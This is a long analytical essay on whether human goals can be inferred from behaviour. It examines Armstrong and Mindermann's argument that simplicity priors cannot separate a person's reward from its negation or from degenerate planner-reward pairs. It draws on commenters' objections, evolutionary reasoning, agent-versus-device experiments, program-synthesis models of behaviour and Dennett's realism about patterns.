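He was right about this. A program can turn a secret 128-bit number into a billion random-looking digits. If one file holds the digits and a second holds both the digits and the secret number, the two files are almost exactly the same size when fully compressed, because the shortest program for the digits already includes the number. Armstrong needed to show whether human biases resemble the secret number or an unrelated image.

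*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later and shorter statement of Armstrong's case, has the same gap. It claims that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy. When a commenter asked whether this was true, given how much information behaviour contains, the reply was that "people are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases. Under Kokotajlo's hypothesis it is not simpler, because the fully rational account needs a reward function that matches everything the person does, including mistakes, and the shortest way to write that function would be to run the real planner on the real reward.

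Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy. But he thought that anyone who believed in such a method should have to support the claim, and that the failure to find one was evidence against it. He pointed out that no elementary manipulation of the policy gives anything suitable.

This is weak evidence, because a method that is simple to state can be impossible to carry out. Anyone who knew a person's policy and the length of its shortest program could, in principle, run every program of that length in parallel until one produced the policy. Describing this search takes a few lines of code plus the length, which for a million-bit program is a 20-bit number. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the search would find a program containing the person's goals, but it would have to cover about 2^1,000,000 candidates, so nobody could complete it. Likewise,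 a short program produced the random-looking digits, but nobody could recover the secret number by studying them.

The intended pair also need not be short just because it seems so obvious. Armstrong attributed the intuition that it must be short to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless are often very hard to program. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* illustrates this with Norse mythology. "Thor is angry" is a short explanation of a storm for someone with a human brain, which already has the concept of anger. For a machine without that concept, it is much longer than the theory of electromagnetism.

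Veedrac replied that if the Norse had seen a real figure in the sky hurling lightning, they could only reasonably have concluded that it had a mind, since any other explanation would have required a vast amount of coincidence. Human behaviour is closer to that case than to ordinary lightning. People book flights months ahead and apologise for being late, and a short program for such behaviour very probably contains something that represents the future and other people. This makes Kokotajlo's hypothesis more plausible than a bare list of human actions would suggest, although a program can contain a mind without containing a labelled goal.

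### Are goals like initial conditions?

Kokotajlo's more ambitious objection was that the paper's argument proves too much. Physicists explain a sequence of events, E, by applying laws, L, to initial conditions, C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that E then happens, or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest way to generate E. Kokotajlo argued that if such simple degenerate pairs showed that simplicity fails for human goals, they would also show that it fails for physics, which few philosophers of science would accept on such grounds.

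The parallel with physics shows that the existence of simple degenerate pairs doesn't rule out that the shortest description of a person contains their real goals. The real laws of physics may be the shortest way of generating events, with the degenerate versions built out of them, and the same could be true of people. The parallel gives less support to the claim that the two problems are equally tractable.

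One difference is that physicists can often ignore the choice, as they could with the invisible angels of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. To make predictions, they need Occam's razor only to choose between theories that agree so far but may disagree later. One commenter under Kokotajlo's post gave the example of quantum mechanics, where seemingly random events might be truly random, follow from hidden laws, or have been fixed before the universe began. Physicists make the same predictions in all three cases. The commenter was comfortable with that ambiguity in physics but not in an account of what people want.

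Kokotajlo answered that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. They usually answer by changing the initial conditions and applying the same laws. Under the degenerate law "E happens", the answer is always that nothing would have changed, which is badly wrong. So physicists need the correct split between initial conditions and laws even if they already know everything that will happen.

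Other commenters suggested ways around this. One said that a machine that predicts sequences could take a record of the world so far, add a video of someone posting the codes, and predict what comes next, without separating laws from conditions. Another said that physicists can create the alternative conditions they are curious about by doing experiments. Kokotajlo objected that an experiment shows only what happened in the one actual history. This objection is true but weak, because a physicist who drops a thousand balls from different heights has seen the same law act on a thousand starting points.

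Another comment in the thread developed this into probably the best reply to the analogy. A physical law takes the state of the world at one moment and gives the state at the next, so history contains an enormous number of examples of its inputs and outputs. A human planner takes a whole reward function and gives a whole policy, and an observer sees only one policy and never the reward function behind it. To learn how the planner works, the observer would need to watch it act on other, known reward functions, which no amount of ordinary behaviour provides.

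Armstrong made a related comparison with physics. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task of predicting what happens, including in situations that never arise. An observer with the same resources would know a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, but would still have to decide which parts of it were mistakes.

### When no single reward drives behaviour

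A different objection in the thread is more damaging to Kokotajlo's hypothesis. The commenter expected that if separating laws from initial conditions works, it is because the universe runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting point. They would be astonished if people had a single reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour. If people have no such function, the shortest way to predict a person would have nothing to do with planners and rewards, and the shortest planner-reward pair would be degenerate or strange.

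Kokotajlo replied that this might be true but the paper gave no argument for it. His own post contains a similar worry, though. He expected better theories of the brain to describe many components that don't automatically divide into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should respect and which it should try to improve on, and he thought philosophical disagreements might make that debate impossible to settle.

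Someone who always checks twice that the front door is locked may make the second check out of a real wish for extra security, or out of an anxious habit that they would gladly lose. A program that simulates the relevant parts of their brain will predict the second check without classifying it as either. Someone has to add that classification to turn the simulation into the intended pair. If a person has a thousand independent cases like this, each needing one bit to classify, the intended pair is a thousand bits longer than the simulation, and a simplicity prior will rank the degenerate pairs far above it. If one short rule classifies them all correctly, the added length could be small. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario along these lines, in which a learner needs few normative assumptions and people can supply them by labelling a few examples,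 such as one instance of anchoring marked as a bias.

The shortest program might not even simulate a brain. Kokotajlo imagined a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out one person's policy in giant flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be a very short description of the policy, but it would contain no human goals that a learner could use. He thought a prior that also penalises running time might exclude such cases. Armstrong had already shown that the degenerate pairs still have low complexity under such priors, but Kokotajlo again answered that the intended pair might have the lowest complexity by that measure too.

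The commenter who doubted that people have a single reward also made a statistical argument. If N ways of splitting the policy are all about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1/N, which is tiny when N is very large. This assumes that a split's correctness is unrelated to its length, which is the point in dispute. Kokotajlo pointed out that many of the rivals would be the correct split with an unnecessary twist added, making them slightly longer. His answer does not cover rivals unrelated to the correct split, such as a brain simulation treated as one large reflex.

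Kokotajlo also gave an example in which the simplest explanation seems to give the right goal. Suppose someone says they care about the poor but gives little, gives ineffectively, and gives where others can see. They may care and have a separate excuse for each of these facts. Or they may want other people, and themselves, to believe that they care. The second explanation is much simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason. But the example assumes that the person is reasonably good at getting what they want. Giving in public is evidence of a desire for admiration only if the person can tell what earns admiration. Simplicity helps to choose between goals here because the observer has already assumed roughly what the planner is like.

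The conjecture is plausible but poorly supported. For the argument from biases to show that the intended pair is longer, the biases must be hard to derive from the shortest program for the policy, and Armstrong never established that they are. The doubt about a single reward is a separate reason to expect a gap in length, because the intended pair has to classify things that a prediction can leave unclassified. Nobody has estimated how large the gap is. One commenter thought the impossibility result would hold for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but not for one from our universe, because an observer can learn a great deal about that mind's origins.

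### The sign would still be missing

Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the negated pair is at most c bits longer than the intended pair, by Proposition 8. It comes second in the middle column of the table, ahead of all the degenerate pairs.

Kokotajlo thought this objection also proved too much. He argued that if Occam's razor cannot distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), then it cannot distinguish any theory from a version with two changes that cancel out, and it would be useless everywhere. He added that a search for the simplest theory would not stop at the altered version, because the only way to get that version is to modify the original.

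Armstrong replied that Occam's razor does work in other domains, which shows that inferring values is different. A physicist loses nothing by picking the altered theory, but an assistant that picks the negated pair works against the person it is meant to help.

The negated pair also isn't always a modification of the original. Engineers often describe the same machine either as maximising a reward or as minimising a cost, and neither description is the natural one from which the other is derived. A language with equally short words for "highest" and "lowest" could make the two pairs tie for shortest, and one with a slightly shorter word for "lowest" could make the negated pair the shortest.

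Any evidence that human behaviour comes from goals and plans would support both pairs. It could show that the shortest description of a person contains a table of scores with the warm room at one end and the shock at the other. But a learner would still need one more bit of information, from a source other than the person's behaviour, to know which end the person wants.

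## Treating people as random programs or as evolved creatures

The missing bit of information could come from background facts about what people are and how they came to exist. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner lacks this background, and Veedrac thought this was why it could not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

### Two priors

In the arbitrary-program model, the learner fixes a programming language and gives every program a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program loses weight whenever it predicts the person badly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this scheme for *devices*, systems that an observer describes only by how inputs lead to outputs. The scheme predicts extremely well. If a program of length ℓ describes a person correctly, the learner's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the learner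 watches. For a person whose shortest program is a million bits long, the excess over a whole lifetime is at most a million bits.

This model contains no goals. To infer goals, the learner must also split its learned policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about this step.

In the structured-agent model, the learner starts with a limited family of planners, a set of possible goals, and a probability for each, based on what it knows about the creature. In Orseau and colleagues' version, the planner takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a mistake. The learner could also use knowledge of the creature's history, such as the fact that its ancestors survived.

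Behaviour never changes the odds between the intended pair and its negation, so such background knowledge helps determine the sign only if it makes one of them more probable before any behaviour is observed.

### Veedrac's objection

Besides objecting that people are not randomly sampled programs, Veedrac raised at least two problems, in the comments under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, for the claim that the perfectly failing person is about as simple as the competent one. First, people seem to know which mental states are good and which are bad, which suggests that there is something objective to learn. A later section examines this knowledge. Second, the claim needs an argument that carries over from mathematical functions to physical people, and Veedrac did not know how anyone could approach that. This second problem raises a question about ancestry, which this section discusses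 next, and another about the inside of the brain, which the next section covers.

Veedrac compared preference to temperature. A scale can assign larger numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, and a simplicity prior gives almost no reason to choose one over the other. Anders Celsius originally set the boiling point of water at 0 and the freezing point at 100, so a machine that maximised the reading on his thermometer would have made the room colder. Some things are hotter than others whichever scale is used. Veedrac argued that a proof that many reward functions fit one person likewise shows only that the numbers are arbitrary, and that the person's preference is still a fact.

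The comparison with a thermometer is a good one, but the learner lacks an equivalent way to check its interpretation. Anyone unsure whether a higher reading means hotter or colder can hold the thermometer near a fire. To work out what a person wants, the learner would have to rely on knowledge of the origins of those wants instead.

The commenter under Kokotajlo's critique who exempted minds from our own universe gave the example of aliens, whose values an observer could infer from how they probably evolved and what they seem to say about those values. People, for example, say that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. Armstrong replied that such a remark is just another action, and that an observer needs some assumption to decide whether it is true. The theorem already covers speech, because a policy includes everything the person would ever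 say and the negated pair reproduces every word. The aliens' origins are a more promising source of evidence than their speech.

### What survival shows

Armstrong disagrees that more facts would help. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that a superintelligent machine could have all of Wikipedia and all social science research, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. Wikipedia includes the theory of evolution, which raises the question of whether knowing that someone's ancestors survived makes it less likely that the person is a shock-seeker who always fails.

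Suppose each creature in an ancestral population has to choose between the two doors. Those that take the warm room leave three surviving offspring, and those that take the shock leave one. Offspring inherit their parent's design, and the population starts with equal numbers of four designs.

| Goal | Planner | Door taken | Share at the start | Share after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
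| Warmth | Picks the highest score | Warm room | 25% | 49.8% |
| Shocks | Picks the lowest score | Warm room | 25% | 49.8% |
| Warmth | Picks the lowest score | Shock | 25% | 0.2% |
| Shocks | Picks the highest score | Shock | 25% | 0.2% |

After five generations, nearly every creature chooses the warm room. Half of the population wants warmth and plans well, and the other half wants shocks but plans so badly that it always chooses the room it doesn't want. These two designs stay equally common because they choose the same room and leave the same number of offspring. If the competent warmth-seekers had started out nine times as common as the failing shock-seekers, they would still be nine times as common.

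By Bayes' rule, the probability of a design, given that its ancestors survived, is proportional to how often it arises times its chance of survival. If survival depends only on behaviour, a pair and its negation are equally likely to survive, so survival cannot change the odds between them.

Selection favours creatures that are good at leaving descendants, and a creature that wants shocks but never gets one is very good at that. Evolution therefore doesn't rule out creatures that always fail to get what they want. A learner that knows a creature is good at surviving needs a further premise to conclude that it is good at getting what it wants.

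### When one design costs more

Survival depends on how much energy a brain uses as well as on the behaviour it produces. Suppose the shock-seeker's brain is an ordinary brain with two extra circuits, one that reverses the scores and one that reverses the choice. If powering them reduces the number of offspring by a thousandth, the ratio of shock-seekers to warmth-seekers is multiplied by 0.999 each generation. After 10,000 generations, it has fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

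A simplicity prior penalises a randomly sampled program only once for two unnecessary minus signs, by at most c bits, whereas selection acts against an evolved creature's unnecessary circuits in every generation, so a tiny disadvantage can become decisive. Veedrac was therefore right that the argument about formulas does not automatically transfer to physical people.

The argument from the resources needed to build a brain works only if the reversal needs extra parts. A brain that stores how bad each room is and chooses the lowest number might need no more cells than one that stores how good each room is and chooses the highest. An observer could say that the first creature wants low numbers and gets them, or that it wants high numbers and always fails to get them. Both descriptions refer to the same cells, so no fact about ancestry can favour either.

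The observer could choose by adding a premise about labels. One such premise is that a creature wants whatever its brain steers it towards. At the two doors, this implies that the creature wants warmth, but it assumes that the creature succeeds in pursuing what it wants. Another is that a creature wants whatever helped its ancestors to reproduce. This also implies that the creature wants warmth, but it makes a couple's use of contraception a mistake, and few people would accept that as an account of what the couple want. The observer could also choose by using a premise about feelings, such as that people want what feels good, if the observer knew how each room felt.

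Armstrong himself suggests that people's goals and their expectations of how others will act seem to have evolved together, because using one set of machinery for both jobs was easier than using two. This does not settle the sign of those goals, since a species that sought shocks but kept failing to get them could save the same effort by using its own reversed machinery to predict its neighbours. Neither Armstrong nor Veedrac offered biological evidence about what was easy for evolution to build.

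### What people have in common

Common ancestry is more useful for showing that people are alike. Suppose a competent warmth-seeker has a child with a mutation that reverses the planner. The child takes the shock and probably leaves few descendants. A child with only a reversed goal does the same. The parent's behaviour survives these mutations only if both happen together. If each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance and the two are independent, both happen in one in a trillion births.

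Nearly all descendants of one ancestor will therefore share that ancestor's sign, whichever it was. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner starts again with every person, so it would need a separate bit for each of about eight billion people, whereas a learner that accounts for common descent needs one bit for everyone.

The same reasoning makes partial reversals unlikely. A person probably uses much of the same machinery to pursue warmth, food and company. If that machinery picks the option with the highest score, reversing only the score for warmth sends the person into the shock. To keep the behaviour the same, the planner would also need an exception for warmth alone. A goal reversed only on Sundays would need an equally well-matched exception, which would bring no selective advantage.

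Assuming that people share a planner also rules out the indifferent reading, in which people act on reflex and want nothing. Suppose one person always chooses a warm room and another always chooses a cool one. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function and can output only one policy, so it cannot account for both people. An observer could still keep this reading by attributing all their differences to different experiences, since a single policy can specify different actions after different histories. The greedy reading is easier to keep, because the same greedy planner can fit everyone if each person's reward function rewards exactly what that person does. The negated reading also remains possible, because −p produces the policies p(R₁) and p(R₂) from −R₁ and −R₂.

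### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues built a learner that starts with equal probabilities that a system is a device or an agent, then uses Bayes' rule to update them from the system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's examples show what this comparison should capture. Physics describes a falling stone better than a "want" to reach the ground does, because the "want" does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device description, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the target", are about equally short. For a neural network that plays Go well without looking ahead, the device description is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short.

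In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The models treat the triangle either as a device that reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, or as an agent that tries to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to each path. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

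| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The learner favours the agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle goes straight to a balloon. It also identifies an agent that takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary, so the agent need not be perfectly rational for the learner to find its goal. The result for the switching path depends on which agents the learner includes in its hypotheses. When Orseau and colleagues excluded agents that can change goals, the agent's figure rose from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device became the better explanation.

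These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a reflex is always nearly as simple as the shortest alternative, because the devices in the experiment cannot plan a route, while the agents can do so without any added description length. Orseau and colleagues point out that in a general programming language, the learner could write the planning method into a device. Describing an agent as a device would then take at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the learner watched. The learner can favour the goal explanation by a wide margin only because the experiment restricts it to simple devices.

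Their method also shows how a choice of planners can settle the sign. Suppose a person chooses T times among A doors, exactly one of which is best according to a candidate goal, and picks that best door k times. Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assume that errors are spread evenly over the other doors. The probability of the person's choices under that goal is then

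(1/(A − 1))^(T−k) / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k visits out of T.

With two doors and ten visits to the warm room, the warmth goal has k = 10 and the shock goal has k = 0. Both goals give these visits a probability of 1/11, so the learner cannot tell whether the person wants warmth or shocks, even though it has a structured model with explicit goals and a planner.

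Now add a cool room and a cold room, and suppose the person again takes the warm room ten times. These choices still have probability 1/11 under the warmth goal, but 1/11 divided by 3^10 under the shock goal, so the learner favours warmth by 59,049 to 1. A shock-seeker who erred at random would sometimes have ended up in the cool or cold room. The shock-seeker of the negated pair instead reliably takes the door that is worst by their own aim, and Orseau and colleagues' family of planners has no such member. If a learner adds this planner to the family, the planner predicts the warm room every time, so no number of visits to that room can rule it out.

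Leaving it out may be sensible, because tiredness and inattention seem more likely to make a person's choices erratic than to make them wrong every time. But the learner did not get this judgement about people's planners from watching the doors.

### Programs fitted to behaviour

Researchers have recently used large language models to write short programs that reproduce what people do. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the arbitrary-program model. Its system, ROTE, takes a record of someone's movements in a simulated world and uses a language model to generate many concise Python programs that would explain them. It then weights the programs by how well they predict. The researchers justify preferring short programs with the same theory of induction that underlies the arbitrary-program model. They also argue that people often treat one another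 as following scripts. For example, we can predict what someone will do at a crossing if we know that they wait for the green light and then go, even if we don't know where they are heading.

In the human studies, 10 participants each acted out 10 scripts on a grid, making 30 moves per script. Another 25 people watched the first 20 moves of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the moves about as accurately as these people did. It did better than they did on repetitive scripts, such as moving in an L-shape, but much worse on some others, including one that stated a goal, which was to move all the pink blocks to a corner. Across the whole project, ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods.

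For human players, ROTE worked best when the prompt required the program to define a set of internal states but put no other constraints on the code. It did worse with stricter templates or with no required structure.

Jha and colleagues say that their work is only about predicting actions, not beliefs or goals. Some of ROTE's programs look as if they contain a goal, such as bringing toys to chairs, but a program needs only the rule that produces the movements. It would make the same predictions for someone who hated seeing toys on chairs and always failed to prevent it. The participants were also acting out the researchers' scripts, so the experiment could not have tested whether ROTE recovers what people want for themselves.

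Related work assumes more about the creature from the start. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) studied choices by 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies that were learning which options paid off. A language model repeatedly rewrote short programs, and the system kept those that best predicted choices it had not used for fitting. The best programs outperformed the leading hand-built models for all three species. In an earlier study of rats, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that prompts worked better when they described the data and suggested a reinforcement-learning framework. So structural knowledge can improve predictions as well as interpretations. However, a simple neural network predicted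 the rats' choices better than the readable programs did, so the programs left out some regularities in the behaviour.

These programs describe how creatures learn from rewards, but the experimenters decide what counts as a reward. The negated reading also fits this kind of model. A standard version assigns a value Q to each option and chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(βQ_a), where β controls how strongly the values guide choice. If Q is +1 for the warm room and −1 for the shock, and β is 2, the person chooses warmth about 98% of the time. Reversing the sign of both values and setting β to −2 leaves every product βQ unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Modellers normally fix the sign of the values by convention, requiring β to be positive.

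People also label the parts. The best programs for the rats included a tendency to repeat earlier choices, which researchers call habit. The code records how strong this tendency is, but not whether the animal likes what is familiar or would be better off without the habit.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, show how much a learner can discover about mistakes when it already knows the goal. They studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle. The researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that answer.

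After the researchers removed answers that looked like slips in procedure, this worked for 3,636 of 7,402 wrong attempts (49.1%). The programs suggest that people often settle for a rule that is too simple. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5.2% when the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers. These results are encouraging for the structured approach, because they show that a learner that knows what people are trying to do can find a specific, checkable explanation for about half of their errors.

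But the method is given the correct program at the start and does not test whether the person wanted to solve the puzzle. Even then, the behaviour does not always identify a single program, since the median wrong answer had two different programs that produced it. In 1.7% of the wrong attempts that the method could reproduce, the program also fitted every example the person had seen. LeGris and colleagues note that such a rule is arguably as valid as the official one. The person may have reasoned well from the examples, and the answer counts as a mistake only because the puzzle's designer had a different rule in mind.

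A program can represent a goal explicitly. In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv use a small grammar to generate goals such as "two circles" in a game with 5,832 possible states. Each goal program specifies a set of states, and the simulated agent aims for one of them. That state scores +1 and every other state scores −1. They compared simulated agents and did not fit the programs to human behaviour. To do that, a researcher would have to add a planner that turns goals into moves, and again assume that the planner pursues the goals rather than avoids them.

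## Whether looking inside a person settles what they want

Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner a person's whole policy but no information about the brain behind it. Two machines can behave identically and work very differently inside, so an observer who could look inside a person might find a difference between wanting warmth and wanting shocks that never shows in behaviour. Armstrong thought that looking inside was a way around the theorem, even though he denied that preferences are facts about the world. Veedrac believed that preferences are real, but came up with the clearest example of a machine whose wiring does not determine its goal.

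### A chess program with its signs reversed

Veedrac's example is a simple computer running a chess program. The program looks ahead, scores each possible outcome, with a win scoring highest, and plays towards the highest score it can force. It stores the scores as floating-point numbers, a standard format in which one bit, the sign bit, is normally 0 for positive numbers and 1 for negative ones.

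Two changes produce a negated pair. A win now gets the lowest score, and the program looks for the lowest score it can force. It plays the same chess as before, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms it wants to lose and always chooses the worst moves for that aim. The last step is to run this second program on a computer that reads the sign bit the other way round, so that 1 stands for positive.

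| | First program, ordinary computer | Second program, reversed computer |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a win | +1 | −1 |
| Sign bit for a win | 0 | 0 |
| Score for a loss | −1 | +1 |
| Sign bit for a loss | 1 | 1 |
| What the program looks for | Highest score | Lowest score |
| Sign bit it looks for | 0 | 0 |

The same wires light up in the same pattern on both computers, provided that the reversed computer uses the ordinary computer's code for "highest" as its code for "lowest", a condition Veedrac didn't mention. Veedrac concluded that the difference between the "rational" and "anti-rational" programs exists only in people's descriptions of the machine, and suspected that the same was true of the indifferent planner. That suspicion is easy to support, because an observer can describe the whole program, including its scores, as one complicated reflex without changing the wiring.

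So complete knowledge of a mechanism does not always settle whether to write its goal as R or −R. Veedrac concluded that Armstrong and Mindermann's reward functions were the wrong place to look for preferences, not that preferences are unreal, and that the difference between good and bad might lie in experience. The chess program is not a useful test of that idea, because few people think it minds losing.

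### Rolling down a mountain

The chess example gives two descriptions of one machine, but a shock-seeker with two extra reversing circuits would be physically different from a warmth-seeker. Veedrac's mountain example is relevant to how simple such a shock-seeker would be.

Two formulas of equal length can correspond to physical systems that differ greatly in complexity, and Proposition 8 is only about formulas. For example, a program that walks downhill on a height map is about as long as one that walks uphill on the same map with every height negated. On real ground, a ball rolls down a mountain without a program or an engine, but climbing the mountain's inverse would require digging a pit in the shape of an upside-down mountain and building a machine that could drive out of it.

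The ball gets down easily because of gravity, but the example doesn't show whether anything in a brain has a similar effect. Veedrac said only that it would not be very surprising if bad experiences produced such an asymmetry, since they differ in kind from good ones.

Armstrong replied that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are two interpretations of the same agent. For example, somebody could describe the ball as wanting to be high up and always failing, and this description requires no pit or engine. Veedrac accepted that the two interpretations were about equally complex, but denied that this showed anything about the complexity of physical things.

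They were arguing about different shock-seekers. One is a second creature with a backwards brain, which may well be harder to build than a warmth-seeker, and an observer who looked inside could check for the extra parts. The other is just the warmth-seeker under another description, so the observer would have no extra parts to look for.

### Temperature scales

Veedrac used temperature to argue that arbitrary numbers can measure something real. Philosophers had made the same comparison long before. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) quotes Donald Davidson's point that air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction. Davidson thought two good accounts of what someone believes could differ in the same harmless way. Dennett called the analogy flawed because he thought two good interpretations of a person could lead to different predictions about what the person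 would do next, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

A goal and its negation always predict the same behaviour, so Dennett's objection does not apply to them, and in that respect they are like two temperature scales. But an assistant that has to improve someone's life needs to know which end of the scale to aim for. Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever scale anyone uses, so a physicist who had never seen a thermometer could still find out which of two rooms was hotter. People also move in a definite direction, away from the shock door and into the warm room, but the comparison with temperature leaves open whether they want to be where they end up.

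### The preference stance

Armstrong thought no fact about the world could settle what a person wants. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he described preferences as interpretations, a view he modelled on Dennett's *intentional stance*. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get those things.

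Armstrong's *preference stance* drops the requirement of rationality. It also has a different purpose, to find out what people want so that someone can give it to them. An observer who takes the intentional stance and gets it wrong will make bad predictions and can learn from them. The preference stance has no such test, because even perfect predictions of a person are compatible with that person having any goal.

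In the comments there, Armstrong denied that an outsider without human assumptions would find one objectively correct set of preferences in people. It was enough for him that people have subjective preferences, which they can partly work out through reflection and empathy.

### When a stance tracks something real

Dennett thought that what we describe by taking a stance can still be real. *Real Patterns* illustrates his test with a 900-dot picture of black bars on a white background, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the width of the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there are not too many exceptions. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

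He then applies the test to a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a vast arrangement of these cells can work as a computer and play chess against itself. To predict the next configuration, an observer who did not recognise the chess would have to calculate the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. One who did could just work out White's best move. That prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the computer, but it takes far less calculation.

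According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a Spanish article on Dennett's realism, some predictions can be made only from such higher-level perspectives, and anyone who does not adopt those perspectives misses something real. On that view, Armstrong's outside observer, who predicts everyone perfectly but credits them with no particular preferences, overlooks a fact about people. Armstrong therefore moves too quickly from "a preference is an interpretation" to "a preference is not a fact about the world", since some interpretations capture what is there much better than others.

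But Dennett's test does not determine the sign. A player that tries to get checkmated and always fails makes the same moves, which are just as hard to predict. More generally, the negation of the intended pair is at most c bits longer, so if the intended pair is short enough to count as a real pattern, the negation is too, unless the original barely passes the test.

Dennett accepted ties of this kind. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Both do well over the long run. They sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

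A footnote gives a case closer to Armstrong's. Two people agree exactly about how a machine will behave, but interpret it as two different computers. Both think it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which computer it really is. The intended and negated readings of the person with the smudged sign differ in the same way over what counts as an error.

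Dennett allows someone who only wants to predict Ella to choose whichever interpretation is convenient. An assistant has to act on its interpretation, and the wrong one could hurt her. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, argued that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for the job he gives it, and that Dennett systematically avoids discussing exactly how beliefs and desires relate to more physical levels. An observer would need an account of that relation to work out what someone wants by looking into their brain.

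### Three levels of access

In August 2020, Armstrong described three levels of access an observer might have to an agent, such as a robot. With *black-box* access, the observer can put the robot in any situation and record what it does, which is enough to learn its policy. With *white-box* access, the observer can also follow the robot's source code step by step, but random strings replace the names of its parts. With *structured white-box* access, the observer has the names too, and can see which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

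Armstrong thought that people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. They watch each other's behaviour and have a built-in theory of what causes it. For example, if someone freezes on stage, onlookers assume that the person is afraid.

An observer who knows only a robot's policy cannot be sure of its mechanism, because adding parts that do nothing would not change its behaviour. Armstrong accepts that favouring simplicity works very well here, since it removes the useless parts. It works much less well at the next step, which is labelling the parts of the mechanism. Suppose two parts of the robot both take in observations and both send signals to the action selector. Armstrong pointed out that a part could be labelled "tuna" without changing the shape of the diagram, and swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" would not change it either.

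An observer can also move the boundaries between parts. Shrinking the belief and preference parts until they are only wires, and counting everything else as the action selector, gives essentially the indifferent pair. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where the boundaries lie. Expanding the preference part until it includes nearly everything gives the greedy or the anti-greedy pair.

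A commenter objected that boundaries between modules add very little to the length of a system's description, and that dividing the system into modules usually makes the description shorter overall. For example, ice hockey teams change ends for the second period. If we describe the net each team attacks separately from its tactics, we can explain what all the players do next by swapping the two nets. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description may not separate preferences from everything else.

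The hockey example is good evidence that a goal can be a natural part of a description. An observer who applied the same approach to people might well find a part that changes when their aims change. But the example fits the opposite goal equally well. A team that wants to keep the puck out of the opponents' net, but always chooses the worst plan for doing so, would also start shooting at the other end when the teams change ends for the second period.

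Armstrong's remedy was to add assumptions about what the labels mean. One is that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, which would stop an observer from swapping those two labels. It would not help the observer choose between R and −R, because both change equally slowly. His suggestion that red faces and shouting denote anger might help with that choice, since people tend to be angry when things go against them. But an observer would have to know that about people already.

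### What an internal variable stands for

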